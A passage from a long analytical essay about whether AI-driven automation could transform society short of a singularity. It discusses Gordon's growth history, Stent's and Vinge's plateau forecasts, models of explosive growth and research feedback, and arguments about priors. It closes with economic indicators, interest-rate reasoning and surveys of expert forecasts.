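These scores fit the economist Robert Gordon's argument in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* that the century from 1870 to 1970 was unique. That century began, in words quoted by MIT Technology Review, with lives of "household drudgery, darkness, isolation, and early death". In his Prospect essay *The end of economic growth*, Gordon dates the start of rapid growth to 1870, as DeLong does, but thinks that growth slowed again after 1970. He attributes the rapid growth to a cluster of "Great Inventions" in the late nineteenth century.

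He thinks the century is unrepeatable because so many of its achievements "could happen only once". First Things' *Slow Grow* quotes his example of electric light, where people could replace the match with the light switch only once. The electric lift was a similar one-time change for tall buildings. Econlib's account of the book also lists the internal combustion engine, running water, indoor toilets, television, chemicals and petroleum.

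By 1970, 99% of homes had electricity and 98% had running water, and neither figure can go above 100%. Farm work's share could fall by only four more percentage points. Three of the table's seven rows therefore could not pass after 1970, whatever happened to American life. This supports Gordon's claim that those changes were finished, but it doesn't show that change in general had slowed, because a list of things that earlier generations lacked tends to make the present look uneventful.

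The obvious reply to Gordon is that his list favours physical goods. Someone who thinks the last half-century changed mostly how people learn, meet and form families could choose these rows instead:

| | 1970 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Births to unmarried mothers | 11% | 40% |
| People in their late twenties with a university degree | 16% | 39% |
| Adults who use the internet | none | about nine in ten |
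| New couples who met online | none | about two in five |

All four pass the 20-point threshold in the latest window, but none would pass for 1920–1970. Judged on this list alone, the latest window is revolutionary and Gordon's great century hardly qualifies. If the judges combine the two lists, the scores are 3, 6 and 5 out of eleven.

Work may have changed in a way that neither list captures. The Hudson Institute's essay points out that tens of millions of Americans found they could do their jobs from home when the pandemic arrived. The technology for remote work had been accumulating for years, while some very good observers were lamenting the end of progress. Americans worked about 7% of their paid days at home in 2019 and more than a quarter in the years after the lockdowns. A comparison that ends in 2019 misses this rise of roughly 20 percentage points in half a decade.

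Gordon responds by comparing the computer and the internet with the fall in infant mortality and the arrival of indoor plumbing. Most people would probably agree that saving children and ending the daily hauling of water mattered more. But this comparison is stronger evidence about living standards than about recognisability, because a change can matter enormously without disorienting anyone. A mother from 1920 would have been overjoyed to learn how few babies died in 1970, but the lower death rate would not have made daily life in 1970 any harder for her to understand. Someone from 1970 could cook, drive and use the bathroom in the America of 2020, but might struggle to apply for a job, pay for parking or understand how their grandchildren had met their partners.

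Both lists leave out institutions, which are usually hard to express as percentages. Voting rights are an exception. In Mississippi, under 7% of black adults were registered to vote in 1964, and about 60% were by 1967, after Congress passed the Voting Rights Act. This change involved no invention and does not show up in the growth figures for those years.

### Hindsight, convenient rows and rich places

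The choice of 1870, 1920 and 1970 affects the result, because these dates fit Gordon's special century exactly. If the windows start twenty years later, both 1890–1940 and 1940–1990 score at least four out of seven, which makes two revolutionary half-centuries instead of one. People who already know what happened will also tend to remember the things that changed when they choose which areas of life to score. Nobody in 1870 would have listed screens among the things that mattered in daily life, but they might have listed churchgoing, the cost of lamp oil or the distance to the nearest doctor. One remedy is to take the areas from surveys, diaries and household manuals written at the starting date.

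People who have lived through a change often underrate it. Newman suggests that even his Unrecognizable Age might feel natural to those who reach it a day at a time. So asking elderly people whether the world has become strange to them would be useful, but not enough.

The four rows that reverse Gordon's result show how easily a judge can choose rows to fit a conclusion, even without meaning to. Rows can also overlap: screens need electricity, so including both can count the spread of power lines twice. If two people disagree, each could choose half of the rows before either looks at the data, and publish the scores for each half separately. This would work best for a window that begins today, because nobody knows the results yet. A believer in rapid transformation and a sceptic could set the rows and thresholds for 2026 to 2051 now.

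Judging a country by its richest places, where writers tend to live, can also overstate how much life has changed, because new things arrive there first. In 1930, about 85% of American non-farm homes had electricity, compared with about 10% of farms. A traveller from 1870 would have been bewildered by Chicago but would have found many farms a few hours away by train familiar. Life expectancy was also uneven. In 1920 it was about 45 for black Americans, a level the country as a whole had reached fifty years earlier.

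## Whether such a period would stop short of a singularity

A society could pass every threshold for being unrecognisable without a singularity, but this period might not last long. Some writers expect progress to wind down once machines have made people comfortable. Others think that machines able to do everyone's work would soon do research as well, and that this research would start the runaway growth of a singularity.

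### Stent's golden age

Vinge expected that without superhuman minds, people would get a "glut of technical riches" that they never properly absorbed. He cited *The Coming of the Golden Age*, a 1969 book by Gunther Stent, a molecular biologist at Berkeley, for this forecast. Stent thought progress had been speeding up for thousands of years, but people had formed the idea of progress only about two centuries earlier, when it became fast enough to notice within a lifetime. He argued that progress must have an upper limit and would soon reach it.

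Stent's main reason was psychological. Dickerson and Delbruck, two Caltech professors who reviewed his book in 1970, describe his argument that progress weakens its own cause. People who grow up insecure want power over the world around them, and this desire drives science and industry. Science and industry then make life secure, so the next generation grows up with less of the drive. Stent called the driven type "Faustian man" and thought it had been declining since the nineteenth century. He regretfully saw the beatniks and hippies of his own time as its successors.

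Stent compared the coming golden age to Polynesia, as he imagined it. A minority would keep the machines running. Most other people would have no jobs and would live for pleasure, and some would barely distinguish the real from the imaginary. That society would be unrecognisable. Even if Stent was right about how progress ends, he was describing what a transformation without a singularity might leave behind, so his forecast doesn't show that such a transformation cannot happen.

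### What has happened since 1969

Stent also went through the arts and sciences one by one and gave a reason why each would come to an end.

| Field | Stent's reason | Since 1969 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and biology | The subject matter is finite and few deep problems remain | Biologists learned to splice, read and edit genes, but still can't explain how life began or how brains produce consciousness |
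| Physics | Experiments cost too much, and it is less and less clear what physicists are looking for | Physicists found the Higgs boson in 2012, 48 years after predicting it, with a machine that cost billions of dollars |
| Mathematics | It has no end, but human brains may not be suited to its future problems | Mathematicians proved Fermat's last theorem in the 1990s, and AI systems have begun to prove open results |
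| The arts | Artists have loosened the rules until none are left to break | New forms such as hip-hop and video games brought rules of their own |

Stent's predictions were most accurate for physics. On biology, he could fairly answer that much of the later work applies principles he already knew, and that the problems he considered deepest are still open. But he was wrong to expect research to become less useful once people had overcome hunger, cold and disease. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) lists a century of advances. Among them are cell phones, the GPS satellite system and genetic engineering, all of which came after Stent's book.

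His psychology has held up less well. South Korea became secure faster than almost any other country and now spends about 5% of its output on research, one of the highest shares in the world. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. People were therefore willing to work much harder for the same rate of progress. The finding also suggests a more plausible brake than loss of will, since progress can slow even if everyone remains ambitious when each discovery takes more work than the last.

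Prosperity has weakened one cause of progress, because richer families have fewer children, which eventually means fewer researchers. American growth also slowed around 1970, about when Stent expected a turning point, though Gordon argues this was because the great inventions could happen only once. The economist Tyler Cowen made a related complaint in *The Great Stagnation* (2011), but according to the Hudson Institute essay, he expected only a pause and by 2020 saw it ending with advances in medicine, batteries, computing and remote work.

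Dickerson objected that Stent had overlooked the closest precedent, the beginning of farming. Early farmers domesticated most of the useful plants and animals fairly quickly, then added few more for thousands of years. A farmer who measured progress by newly domesticated species would have concluded that progress was over. But surplus food supported craftsmen, and later cities and writing, none of which a hunter could have foreseen. This is a good answer to the claim that security makes people idle, but it is less reassuring about timing. More than five thousand years passed between the first farms in the Middle East and the first cities, so a plateau could easily outlast everyone who lived through the preceding change.

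In the 1990s, the science writer John Horgan took Stent's argument as the starting point for *The End of Science*. Salon (1996) reviewed that book among others and complained that such works flatter readers by telling them their own time is like no other. The same complaint applies to forecasts of a singularity, but it doesn't show that either kind of forecast is false.

### Vinge's plateau in computing

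Vinge gave a more technical reason why progress might end. He thought a single brain cell might do far more computing than most people believed, in which case the computers of 1992 might be ten billion times less powerful than a brain. Engineers would then fail to automate the design work that further improvement requires, and hardware performance would start to level off in the early 2000s. People would have very powerful machines that never "woke up", and would probably regard the period as a golden age, although progress would have ended.

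The clock speed of ordinary processors stopped rising much after about 2005, around when Vinge's scenario had hardware progress levelling off. Faster chips had become too hot, so engineers put many processors on each chip, and software took over much of chip layout. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, reports, using figures from Epoch AI, that total computing power for AI has doubled every seven months since 2022. So the plateau that Vinge described has not arrived, although one could still come later.

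Vinge offers almost no argument for the other half of his forecast, that people would never properly absorb the riches. Adoption is often slow, but factory owners did eventually reorganise around electricity, even though it took them 40 years. According to Vinge, Stent himself wrote that the development of transhuman intelligence would be enough to overturn his own forecast. In mathematics, where Stent's only worry was the limits of the human brain, machines may already be overcoming those limits.

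### How automated production could tip over

Binder calculated how fast an automated economy could grow if nobody invented anything, but he doesn't expect that condition to last. He writes that within a few doublings, AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones, and the technology they built would transform production again. If the economy doubled every year or two, those few doublings would take less than a decade.

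Newman's asteroid scenario in Second Thoughts follows the same path further. In 2055 a company or a country lands ten thousand robots on Ceres, the largest asteroid, and they double their number each year by building more. Ten doublings bring them to about ten million in 2065. By then better materials, fusion power and larger factories have cut the doubling time to six months, so twenty more doublings bring them to ten trillion by 2075. They have also built computers that run ten trillion digital minds, all doing research, with a trillion robots as laboratory technicians. Newman puts this at a million times humanity's research effort, which fits Forethought's rough count of ten million human researchers.

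Newman chose an asteroid because it removes the usual reasons for delay, since Ceres has no workers to displace and no residents to object to factories. If there was one digital mind per robot throughout, the research force on Ceres would not equal humanity's until 2065, and for the first ten years the project would be a very fast-growing mine. It leads to a singularity later because someone puts every available mind to work on research and those minds keep making useful discoveries. A reader pointed out that robots could copy themselves and correct their own errors without human-level intelligence. Such robots could fill the asteroid without adding to research, which would be an enormous industrial expansion with no singularity.

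Even ten trillion digital minds might not amount to a singularity in Vinge's sense. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a different and better kind of mind. He doubted that a dog's mind would ever reach a human insight, however fast it ran. Trillions of minds, each about as good as a human researcher, seem closer to the weak kind. But they could work on building the strong kind, so the distinction might not last long.

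The number of AI researchers could also grow much faster than the number of robots. Forethought estimated in March 2025 that AI companies were making models about ten times more efficient to run each year and adding about two and a half times as much computing power to run them, which together would multiply the number of AI workers by 25 a year. If there were a hundred thousand expert-level AI researchers to begin with, they would outnumber all human researchers in less than a year and a half. At Forethought's conservative estimate of fivefold growth a year, this would take just under three years.

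### Diminishing returns and feedback

Chip-makers found that more researchers don't guarantee faster progress. Davidson and colleagues start from a simple version of Good's loop, in which a machine's capability grows at a rate that depends on its current capability. If improvements get harder to find faster than the machine gets better at finding them, growth fades towards zero. If the machine gets better faster, its capability becomes infinite at a finite date. These cases correspond to b below zero and b above zero, respectively, in the growth equation from the first section.

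They then extend the loop to the whole economy. AI does some of the tasks in every sector, including research. Its work raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more computers, which run more AI workers. Those workers also design better chips and AI software, so each dollar buys more AI work, and they improve techniques in other industries. Growth becomes explosive if a dollar spent on running AI eventually brings back more than a dollar through all these routes combined. So a field can help start an explosion even if its discoveries get steadily harder, to the point where a loop within that field alone couldn't sustain itself.

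The last few steps toward a full return matter most. If each dollar brings back 50 cents, those 50 cents bring back 25, and so on, the total comes to two dollars, including the first. At 90 cents per dollar the total is ten dollars, at 99 cents it is a hundred, and at a full dollar it has no limit.

Davidson and colleagues estimate how close the economy is to explosive growth from labour's share of income, how fast the returns to research diminish in software and hardware, and the share of tasks AI does in each sector. Using estimates by Bloom's group and others, they find that growth becomes explosive once AI does 13% of the tasks in every sector. At 8%, long-run growth is twice as fast as it would otherwise be. Hardware research matters most, because its returns have diminished much more slowly than those in other fields. In their column, they say that automating a hardware research task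 contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating a task in ordinary production, but in their working paper they put the figure at about five times.

Thirteen per cent is surprisingly low. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have taken over about 1.7% of people's remaining tasks every year since 1950, or about 13% every eight years, and no explosion has followed. This may be partly because earlier machines did little research, but computers have helped to design computers for decades, so that can't be the whole explanation.

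The more likely reason is that the model sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at exactly 1, so bottlenecks never hold back output. Davidson and colleagues say they consider such bottlenecks important. With an elasticity below 1 the explosion fades, though they show that machines can offset this by taking over new tasks fast enough. The argument therefore depends on how long the last tasks take to automate, as it did between Binder and the economists.

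### An explosion that takes decades to show

The same model can give very different dates for a singularity. In one illustrative calculation, which ignores bottlenecks, AI does all software research and a small share of the work everywhere else, and output becomes infinite within six years. But Davidson and colleagues find that close to the threshold for explosive growth, the explosion may take many decades.

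Under the growth equation, those decades could be quite undramatic. If automation raised growth to 4% a year and b to 0.1, the economy would be just past the threshold for a singularity.

| Years from the start | Growth rate | Output | Output at a steady 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.2% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 4.5% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 50 | 5% | 9.3 | 7.4 |
| 250 | infinite | infinite | about 22,000 |

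In the equation, output becomes infinite after 250 years, so nobody alive at the start would see it happen. They would see an economy that grows about twice as fast as the United States does now and becomes roughly nine times as large in 50 years. Many of them might find their society unrecognisable by then. Something else would almost certainly change b long before the 250 years had passed. An economy can therefore meet the mathematical condition for an explosion and still grow rapidly for a whole lifetime without reaching a singularity.

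Davidson and colleagues present their result as a claim about what is possible. One of them, Anton Korinek, now works at Anthropic's research institute, though he did this research at the University of Virginia.

### What a full explosion would bring

MacAskill and Moorhouse think a much faster course is likely. They expect AI to match human research effort within two decades, and think it more likely than not that the following ten years would bring a century of technological progress. Their forecast covers technology as a whole, while Amodei expects something similar for medicine.

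In Forethought's paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the speed by compressing the century after 1925 into a decade. In their version, physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and engineers test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. Astronauts walk on the moon in 1929. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Because human thought doesn't speed up along with technology, they also compare this to technology arriving at its real pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

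In such a decade, governments might have to deal with new weapons, rulers who use AI to hold on to power, claims to resources in space, and digital minds that may deserve rights. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that AI advisers would help, but they expect decisions to be held back by how fast people think and by the timetables of institutions. People could no longer count on having a generation to learn from their mistakes. Koselleck described the same situation, in which experience stops being a guide, but here the change would be ten times as fast.

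The forecast is based on a calculation of research effort. Discoveries get harder as a field advances, and researchers who work at the same time often duplicate one another's work. With both effects included, the estimate is that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold by the end of that decade, nearly doubling every year. In the conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold. That would still be more than enough if equipment shortages and slow experiments made ten times as much thinking necessary.

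That margin leaves room for considerable errors, but part of the forecast depends on how they count progress. They argue that a century's worth could come from mathematics, computer science and simulation even if medicine stood still, because they average progress across fields. Most people would not experience that as a century of change. Daily life would become unrecognisable only if discoveries reached factories, clinics and homes, which is where the slow steps are.

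### Research that needs experiments

The fastest route to a singularity would be a software-only loop, which needs no new factories. AI systems that do research would find ways to run more and better AI researchers on the same computers, and these would find further improvements. Forethought's paper gives roughly even odds that this loop would make AI progress accelerate, and adds that progress would eventually have to level off.

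Progress accelerates only if doubling the research effort at least doubles the software's performance, and this must hold over many doublings. Forethought describes a possible failure in which the first generation of AI researchers doubles the performance of the next, but that generation achieves only a 1.5-fold gain. If the gains, measured in doublings, kept shrinking in the same proportion, the total improvement would level off at about fivefold.

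Erdil and Barnett think a software-only singularity is less likely than not. In their Epoch AI article, they report that earlier work put the odds at about even, but only by assuming that research needs nothing except thought. AI research also needs experiments, which use computing power. If more thinking can't easily make up for fewer experiments, the loop in which AI improves AI runs short of experiments.

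The weak-links formula shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose thinking and experiments each make up half the cost of research. Better software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, but the number of experiments doesn't change.

| Number of AI researchers | Research output, elasticity 0.7 | Research output, elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times as many | 2.4 | 3.2 |
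| 100 times as many | 3.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 times as many | 4.5 | 32 |
| Unlimited | 5 | unlimited |

With an elasticity of 0.7, the first tenfold increase in researchers more than doubles research output, while the third raises it by only a fifth. Each improvement is also harder to find than the last. Erdil and Barnett conclude that at this elasticity a software-only loop would end before making AI even ten times more efficient.

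They take 0.7 from an estimate of how easily labour and machines replace each other in American manufacturing. They know of no good estimate for AI research and can't rule out a value of 1 or more. Their other evidence is indirect. Computing power for AI experiments and the efficiency of AI software have both been growing three- to fourfold a year, faster than in any other branch of software they looked at, which suggests that experiments matter but doesn't show how much.

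MacAskill and Moorhouse reasonably reply that more thought can get more out of experiments. With enough AI researchers, a laboratory could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing each experiment, reuse old data and replace some physical tests with simulations. This is an argument for a higher elasticity. The right-hand column of the table shows the effect this would have, though even there research output rises much more slowly than the number of researchers.

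A shortage of experiments stops the software-only loop, but AI could also help make more chips, which would allow more experiments. That kind of explosion would be slower because new factories take time to build, so the rest of the economy would have time to change first.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The leading AI companies are trying to start this loop. Davidson and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI have stated plans to use their models to develop the next ones. Binder reports that researchers at the leading companies have largely stopped writing their own code, which suggests that these plans are well under way. But Binder does not measure how much sooner new models arrive as a result.

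A large change in how researchers work can make a modest difference to their results. If writing code made up a quarter of the cost of research and became free, research output would rise by a third at an elasticity of 0.5 and nearly double at 0.7, according to the weak-links formula. Both gains would be larger if researchers spent the time they saved on other parts of the job. Figures for the share of code that AI writes are therefore compatible with anything from a small improvement in the pace of research to a doubling, and companies that sell AI have an interest in promoting the larger estimate.

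Erdil and Barnett point out that programmers have been automating their own work for decades, first with libraries of ready-made code and then with AI assistants, and that equipment makers have done the same for laboratory work. Science did not speed up dramatically. They were writing in 2025, before AI agents took over as much of the coding as Binder describes, so their evidence concerns much weaker tools. It still shows that a research field can automate much of its work and depend on the steps that remain.

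### How long the middle could last

The order in which machines take over work probably matters more than any single growth rate. If they take over ordinary work before research, Binder's figures allow for a complete transformation. An economy that reinvested half its output and doubled every 20 months would grow 32-fold in a little over eight years. People would have lost their jobs, and governments their main source of taxes, whether or not research took off afterwards. On Jones and Tonetti's slower path, growth rises only gently for about 75 years.

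If AI automates research first, this middle period could be very short. Machines would be far better than people at inventing things before there were enough robots to change how most people lived, and a singularity would then transform daily life. AI's recent record in coding and mathematics points towards this order. Erdil and Barnett's point about experiments counts against it, because an AI that thinks well but can't get enough chips or laboratory results may be stuck until robots and factories catch up.

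People might also try to stop short of a singularity deliberately, by using machines for ordinary work and forbidding them to improve themselves. Vinge argued that this was hopeless because every advance in automation gives its owner such an economic and military advantage that a ban "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Newman is less certain, and allows that the world might decide not to build advanced AI, or that a war might cut off the supply of chips.

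A ban on self-improvement would be harder to enforce than a ban on AI as a whole. Inspectors can find a large data centre by the electricity it uses, but they could not easily tell from the outside whether its machines were doing a company's accounts or designing their successors.

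## Signs that would tell the views apart

Power generation, robot sales and wages should eventually show which view is closest to the truth. How much any one figure should change someone's mind depends on how likely they thought a transformation was beforehand, and those estimates differ widely.

### The odds before any evidence

In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, the essayist Freddie deBoer argues that people should be extremely sceptical of claims that they live at a turning point in history. He adapts the Copernican principle from cosmology, which holds that people on Earth have no privileged view of the universe. Humans have existed for about 250,000 years, and he assumes they will last another 50,000. A life of 100 years is one part in 3,000 of that span, or 0.033% (he wrote 0.33%), so it is very unlikely to overlap with the most important period. He also doubts such claims because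 people naturally overrate their own time.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, replies that the answer depends on the kind of event.

| If such events fall evenly across | Share within a present lifetime | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 0.03% | The largest asteroid strike |
| Everyone who has ever lived | 7% | The greatest playwright |
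| Technical and economic progress | about 15% | The most important invention |

The 7% is the share of all humans ever born who are alive now. For the last row, Alexander counts each doubling of output or productivity equally, whenever it happened. He roughly estimates that 20% of all growth in world output and 15% of all growth in productivity happened during deBoer's lifetime. He uses "singularity" in Hanson's sense. There have been two so far, farming and industry, so he doubles the 15% to get about a 30% chance of another in a lifetime.

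That figure could easily be too high. Hanson counted about 26 doublings of the world economy up to 2008. Output has tripled in deBoer's lifetime, which is about 1.6 doublings, or 6% of the total, and doubling this gives 12%. Alexander says that framing the question differently could change his results by a factor of two or three, so 12% is within his margin. Even 12% is 360 times deBoer's figure.

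The abstract of *Copernicanism and the Typicality in Time* (2019) criticizes researchers for often assuming their own time is typical without explaining what they mean. The same problem is central to this dispute, because the answer depends almost entirely on which row of the table people choose. The last row seems right for AI, since nobody could have invented it in the Stone Age.

In *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*, deBoer replies that by Alexander's reasoning, people in the 1810s, 1860s or 1910s had just as much cause to think their time extraordinary. But many of them would have been right, since they lived to see railways, electric light or antibiotics. DeBoer also argues, following Gordon, that progress has slowed since about 1970 and may slow further. Alexander's 15% already allows for some of this, because it comes from productivity figures that include the slowdown.

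DeBoer expects gene editing to fundamentally change many parts of human life within a century. He can also imagine a large share of humanity spending almost all its time in virtual reality within a decade or two. Either could make a society unrecognisable, so his scepticism is mainly about a singularity.

In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, argues that the present is already exceptional. He calculates that at 2% growth a year, the world economy would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size in 8,200 years. The galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as big as today's. If growth can't last much longer than 8,200 years, this century will probably be among the 80 or so fastest-growing ever. Eventually growth must stagnate, explode or end in a collapse. Some readers objected that people might keep finding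 more value in the same materials, and Karnofsky replied in a sequel, *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*.

Karnofsky's argument shows that a break must come but not that it will come soon. If it were equally likely in each of the next 82 centuries, the chance of it happening in this one would be about 1.2%. He relies on Roodman's accelerating curve to expect it sooner, but that curve fits the period since 1950 badly. Even ordinary growth would make the world strange, though. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, the historian Ian Morris points out that a century of growth at 3.5% would make the economy about 30 times bigger, and that the world could not manage this by doing more of what it does now.

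Before any evidence is considered, deBoer's argument implies that a transformation in a given lifetime is almost impossible, while Alexander's implies that it is fairly likely. Karnofsky's implies that a break is certain, but at an unknown date. None of these arguments helps distinguish the automation view from the intelligence explosion view, because either automation or an intelligence explosion could cause the kind of jump Hanson describes.

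### Seven signs

The table assumes that, under the automation view, the change starts when AGI arrives. The thresholds in the last column are rough judgements, set well outside the range seen in ordinary years.

| Sign | Automation view | Gradual view | Intelligence explosion | Recent reading | What would count against a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical output | Growth of 25% a year or more within several years | 1–4% a year | Ordinary at first, then very fast | US industrial output in 2025 within a few per cent of its 2017 level | Over 10% a year for three years in a rich country: gradual |
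| Electricity generation | Growth of 19% a year, then 41% | 2–5% a year | Data centres use much more, the total rises later | World up about 4% in 2024 | Over 10% a year for three years in a rich country: gradual |
| Share of output reinvested | Rises to 40% or more | Stays near 20–25% in rich countries | Rises first for chips and data centres | US about 22% in 2024 | Under 25% five years after AGI: automation |
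| Industrial robots installed | Doubles every year or two | Grows 5–15% a year | Rises late | 542,000 worldwide in 2024 | Under 2 million a year five years after AGI: automation |
| Labour's share of income | Falls steeply | Drifts, and may recover | Changes little until machines leave the laboratory | About 54% in US business in late 2025 | Under 45%: gradual |
| Total factor productivity | May stay near 1% a year | 1–2.5% a year | Well above 3% a year | US 0.97% a year over the five years to 2025 | Over 4% for five years: gradual. Under 1% while output grows 10%: intelligence explosion |
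| Long-term real interest rates | High once investors expect the change | 1–3% | High once investors expect the change | About 2.5% on 30-year US bonds at the end of 2025 | Over 6% without a debt crisis: gradual |

The thresholds for physical output and electricity apply only to rich countries because China's industry grew by more than 10% a year for long periods without advanced AI. The automation figures for electricity are Binder's doubling times converted to yearly rates. The 2024 figure comes from the International Energy Agency.

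Annual installations of industrial robots, as reported by the International Federation of Robotics, have hardly changed since 2022. The consultancy Deloitte expects the number of industrial robots in use to rise from 5 million in 2025 to 5.5 million in 2026, which also suggests a steady pace. Installations would have to double about seven and a half times from their 2024 level to reach 100 million a year. That would take less than eight years if they doubled every year, but 55 years at 10% annual growth. The figures leave out some of what Binder expects, since a humanoid robot in a shop or a hospital doesn't count as an industrial robot.

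Labour's share is at its lowest since American records began in 1947. It averaged about 64% in the second half of the twentieth century and has been falling since around 2000, long before AI could do much office work, so the record low is weak evidence for the automation view. A further slow decline would fit both views. A decisive change might look like the one in a model by Korinek. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that productivity growth in this model could exceed 18% a year while wages collapse, unless governments redistribute the gains.

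Total factor productivity is the best way to tell the automation view from an intelligence explosion. If techniques stayed frozen, as Binder assumes, total output could double while total factor productivity barely rose. An intelligence explosion would raise it by producing many new techniques. In practice the test would be messy, because total factor productivity would look higher than it was if statisticians failed to count all the new robots, computers and AI workers as capital.

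### What moves first

Spending on data centres is an early sign, but it does little to distinguish the three views. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expects the capacity of the largest data centres to rise from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030, or about 17% a year. That is fast, but 92 gigawatts running continuously would use less than 3% of the electricity the world generated in 2024. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report a median forecast that AI will use 7% of American electricity by 2030. A country can build at that pace under any of the three views. Under the automation view, electricity use would also have to surge in steelworks and machine shops.

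Orders for machine tools, power equipment and robots should rise before output does, because factories need them first. Until output rises, the change predicted by the automation view could look like an ordinary construction boom. Binder expects factories to employ more people at first, so labour's share of income might rise before it falls. Wages and productivity lag further, and statisticians revise the productivity figures for years afterwards. An intelligence explosion might first show up inside AI companies, in how quickly each model helps produce the next.

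Interest rates can move earliest of all because they depend on what investors expect. People who expect to be much richer want to spend more now, so borrowers must offer them more to save. In the simplest version, the real interest rate is

r = ρ + θg

where ρ measures impatience, g is expected growth in consumption, and θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue from this relationship that low real rates show markets do not expect transformative AI soon. Rates would also rise if investors expected AI to kill everyone, since they would have no reason to save, so high rates can't show which of the two is coming.

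Low interest rates are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose growth stays at 2% for 20 years, and investors think it might then jump to 30% for ten years. The price of a 30-year bond is the average of its discounted values with and without the jump, using the interest rates that apply in each case.

| Chance investors give to the jump | Real yearly rate on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0% |
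| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| Certain | 12.3% |

A one-in-ten chance of explosive growth adds only a third of a percentage point to the bond's interest rate, a rise that could easily be mistaken for an effect of government borrowing. Money is worth little to people who are already very rich, so the bond's price depends mostly on its value to investors if growth stays ordinary. The actual rate of about 2.5% is therefore evidence that investors are not confident of explosive growth, but they could still think it quite possible.

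### What forecasters expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues collected forecasts of American economic growth from 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. Each person forecast growth in the world as they expected it, then growth if AI progress by 2030 were slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks while matching them on cost and reliability, and robots can assist in any home or factory.

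| Group | Yearly growth, 2025–2029 | Yearly growth, 2045–2049 | 2045–2049 after rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

These figures are medians. The economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance on average, and for that case their typical 80% range for growth in the late 2040s was 1% to 7%. The obstacle to growth they mentioned most often was slow adoption, but they also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) reports that several doubted whether a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

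Binder's assumptions are close to the rapid scenario, but even his slowest growth estimate is about 26% a year, more than seven times the economists' median. Even a careful survey can't settle a disagreement that large. Only about 3% of invited experts completed the questionnaire, which took eight hours on average, though Karger and colleagues adjusted the economists' results for experience and region. They also capped growth at 10% when combining individual forecasts into one distribution, so the combined figures don't show how much weight anyone put on explosive growth.

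Karger and colleagues found that people disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. They contrast this with Cunningham's argument that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and differ over whether such AI will arrive. A table in Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, includes estimates of 1.5 extra percentage points of growth a year from Goldman Sachs and 2.8 from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. Karger and colleagues cite a much lower estimate from Acemoglu, that AI will add only about 0.07 points a year to productivity growth. If Karger and colleagues are right about the source of the disagreement, better AI models alone won't bring the two sides together.

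In 2025, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas drew three possible paths for American output per head. In the first, AI lifts growth slightly above its long-run rate of about 1.9% for a decade, leaving people only a few per cent richer than they would be on the old trend. In the second, a benign singularity sends output almost straight up. In the third, machines wipe out humanity and output falls to zero. The economists saw little evidence for giving either extreme much weight. Their chart has no path for growth of 5% or 10%, though a transformation without a singularity might well produce growth in that range.

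The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys a panel about AI every month. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's April and May 2026 forecasts of how AI will rank on Silver's scale by 2040. Experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, the level of electricity, and another 35% to levels 9 and 10 together. Superforecasters gave nearly the same answers, and both groups had raised their estimates over the previous nine months. Many people evidently think AI could matter as much as farming without expecting explosive growth.

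The median expert on the panel also gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if they did, expected this to happen in 2050. The definition covers only non-physical work, and requires AI to outperform nine in ten professionals at almost all of it for no more than five times the cost. Such a vote would at least provide a date from which to count the five years in the table of signs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes a later survey, in which forecasters expected rapid progress to double growth in advanced economies and add ten years to life expectancy. The growth forecast is roughly the same as the economists', and the gain in life expectancy is large enough to meet the main threshold used earlier for an unrecognisable society.

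### How earlier forecasts turned out

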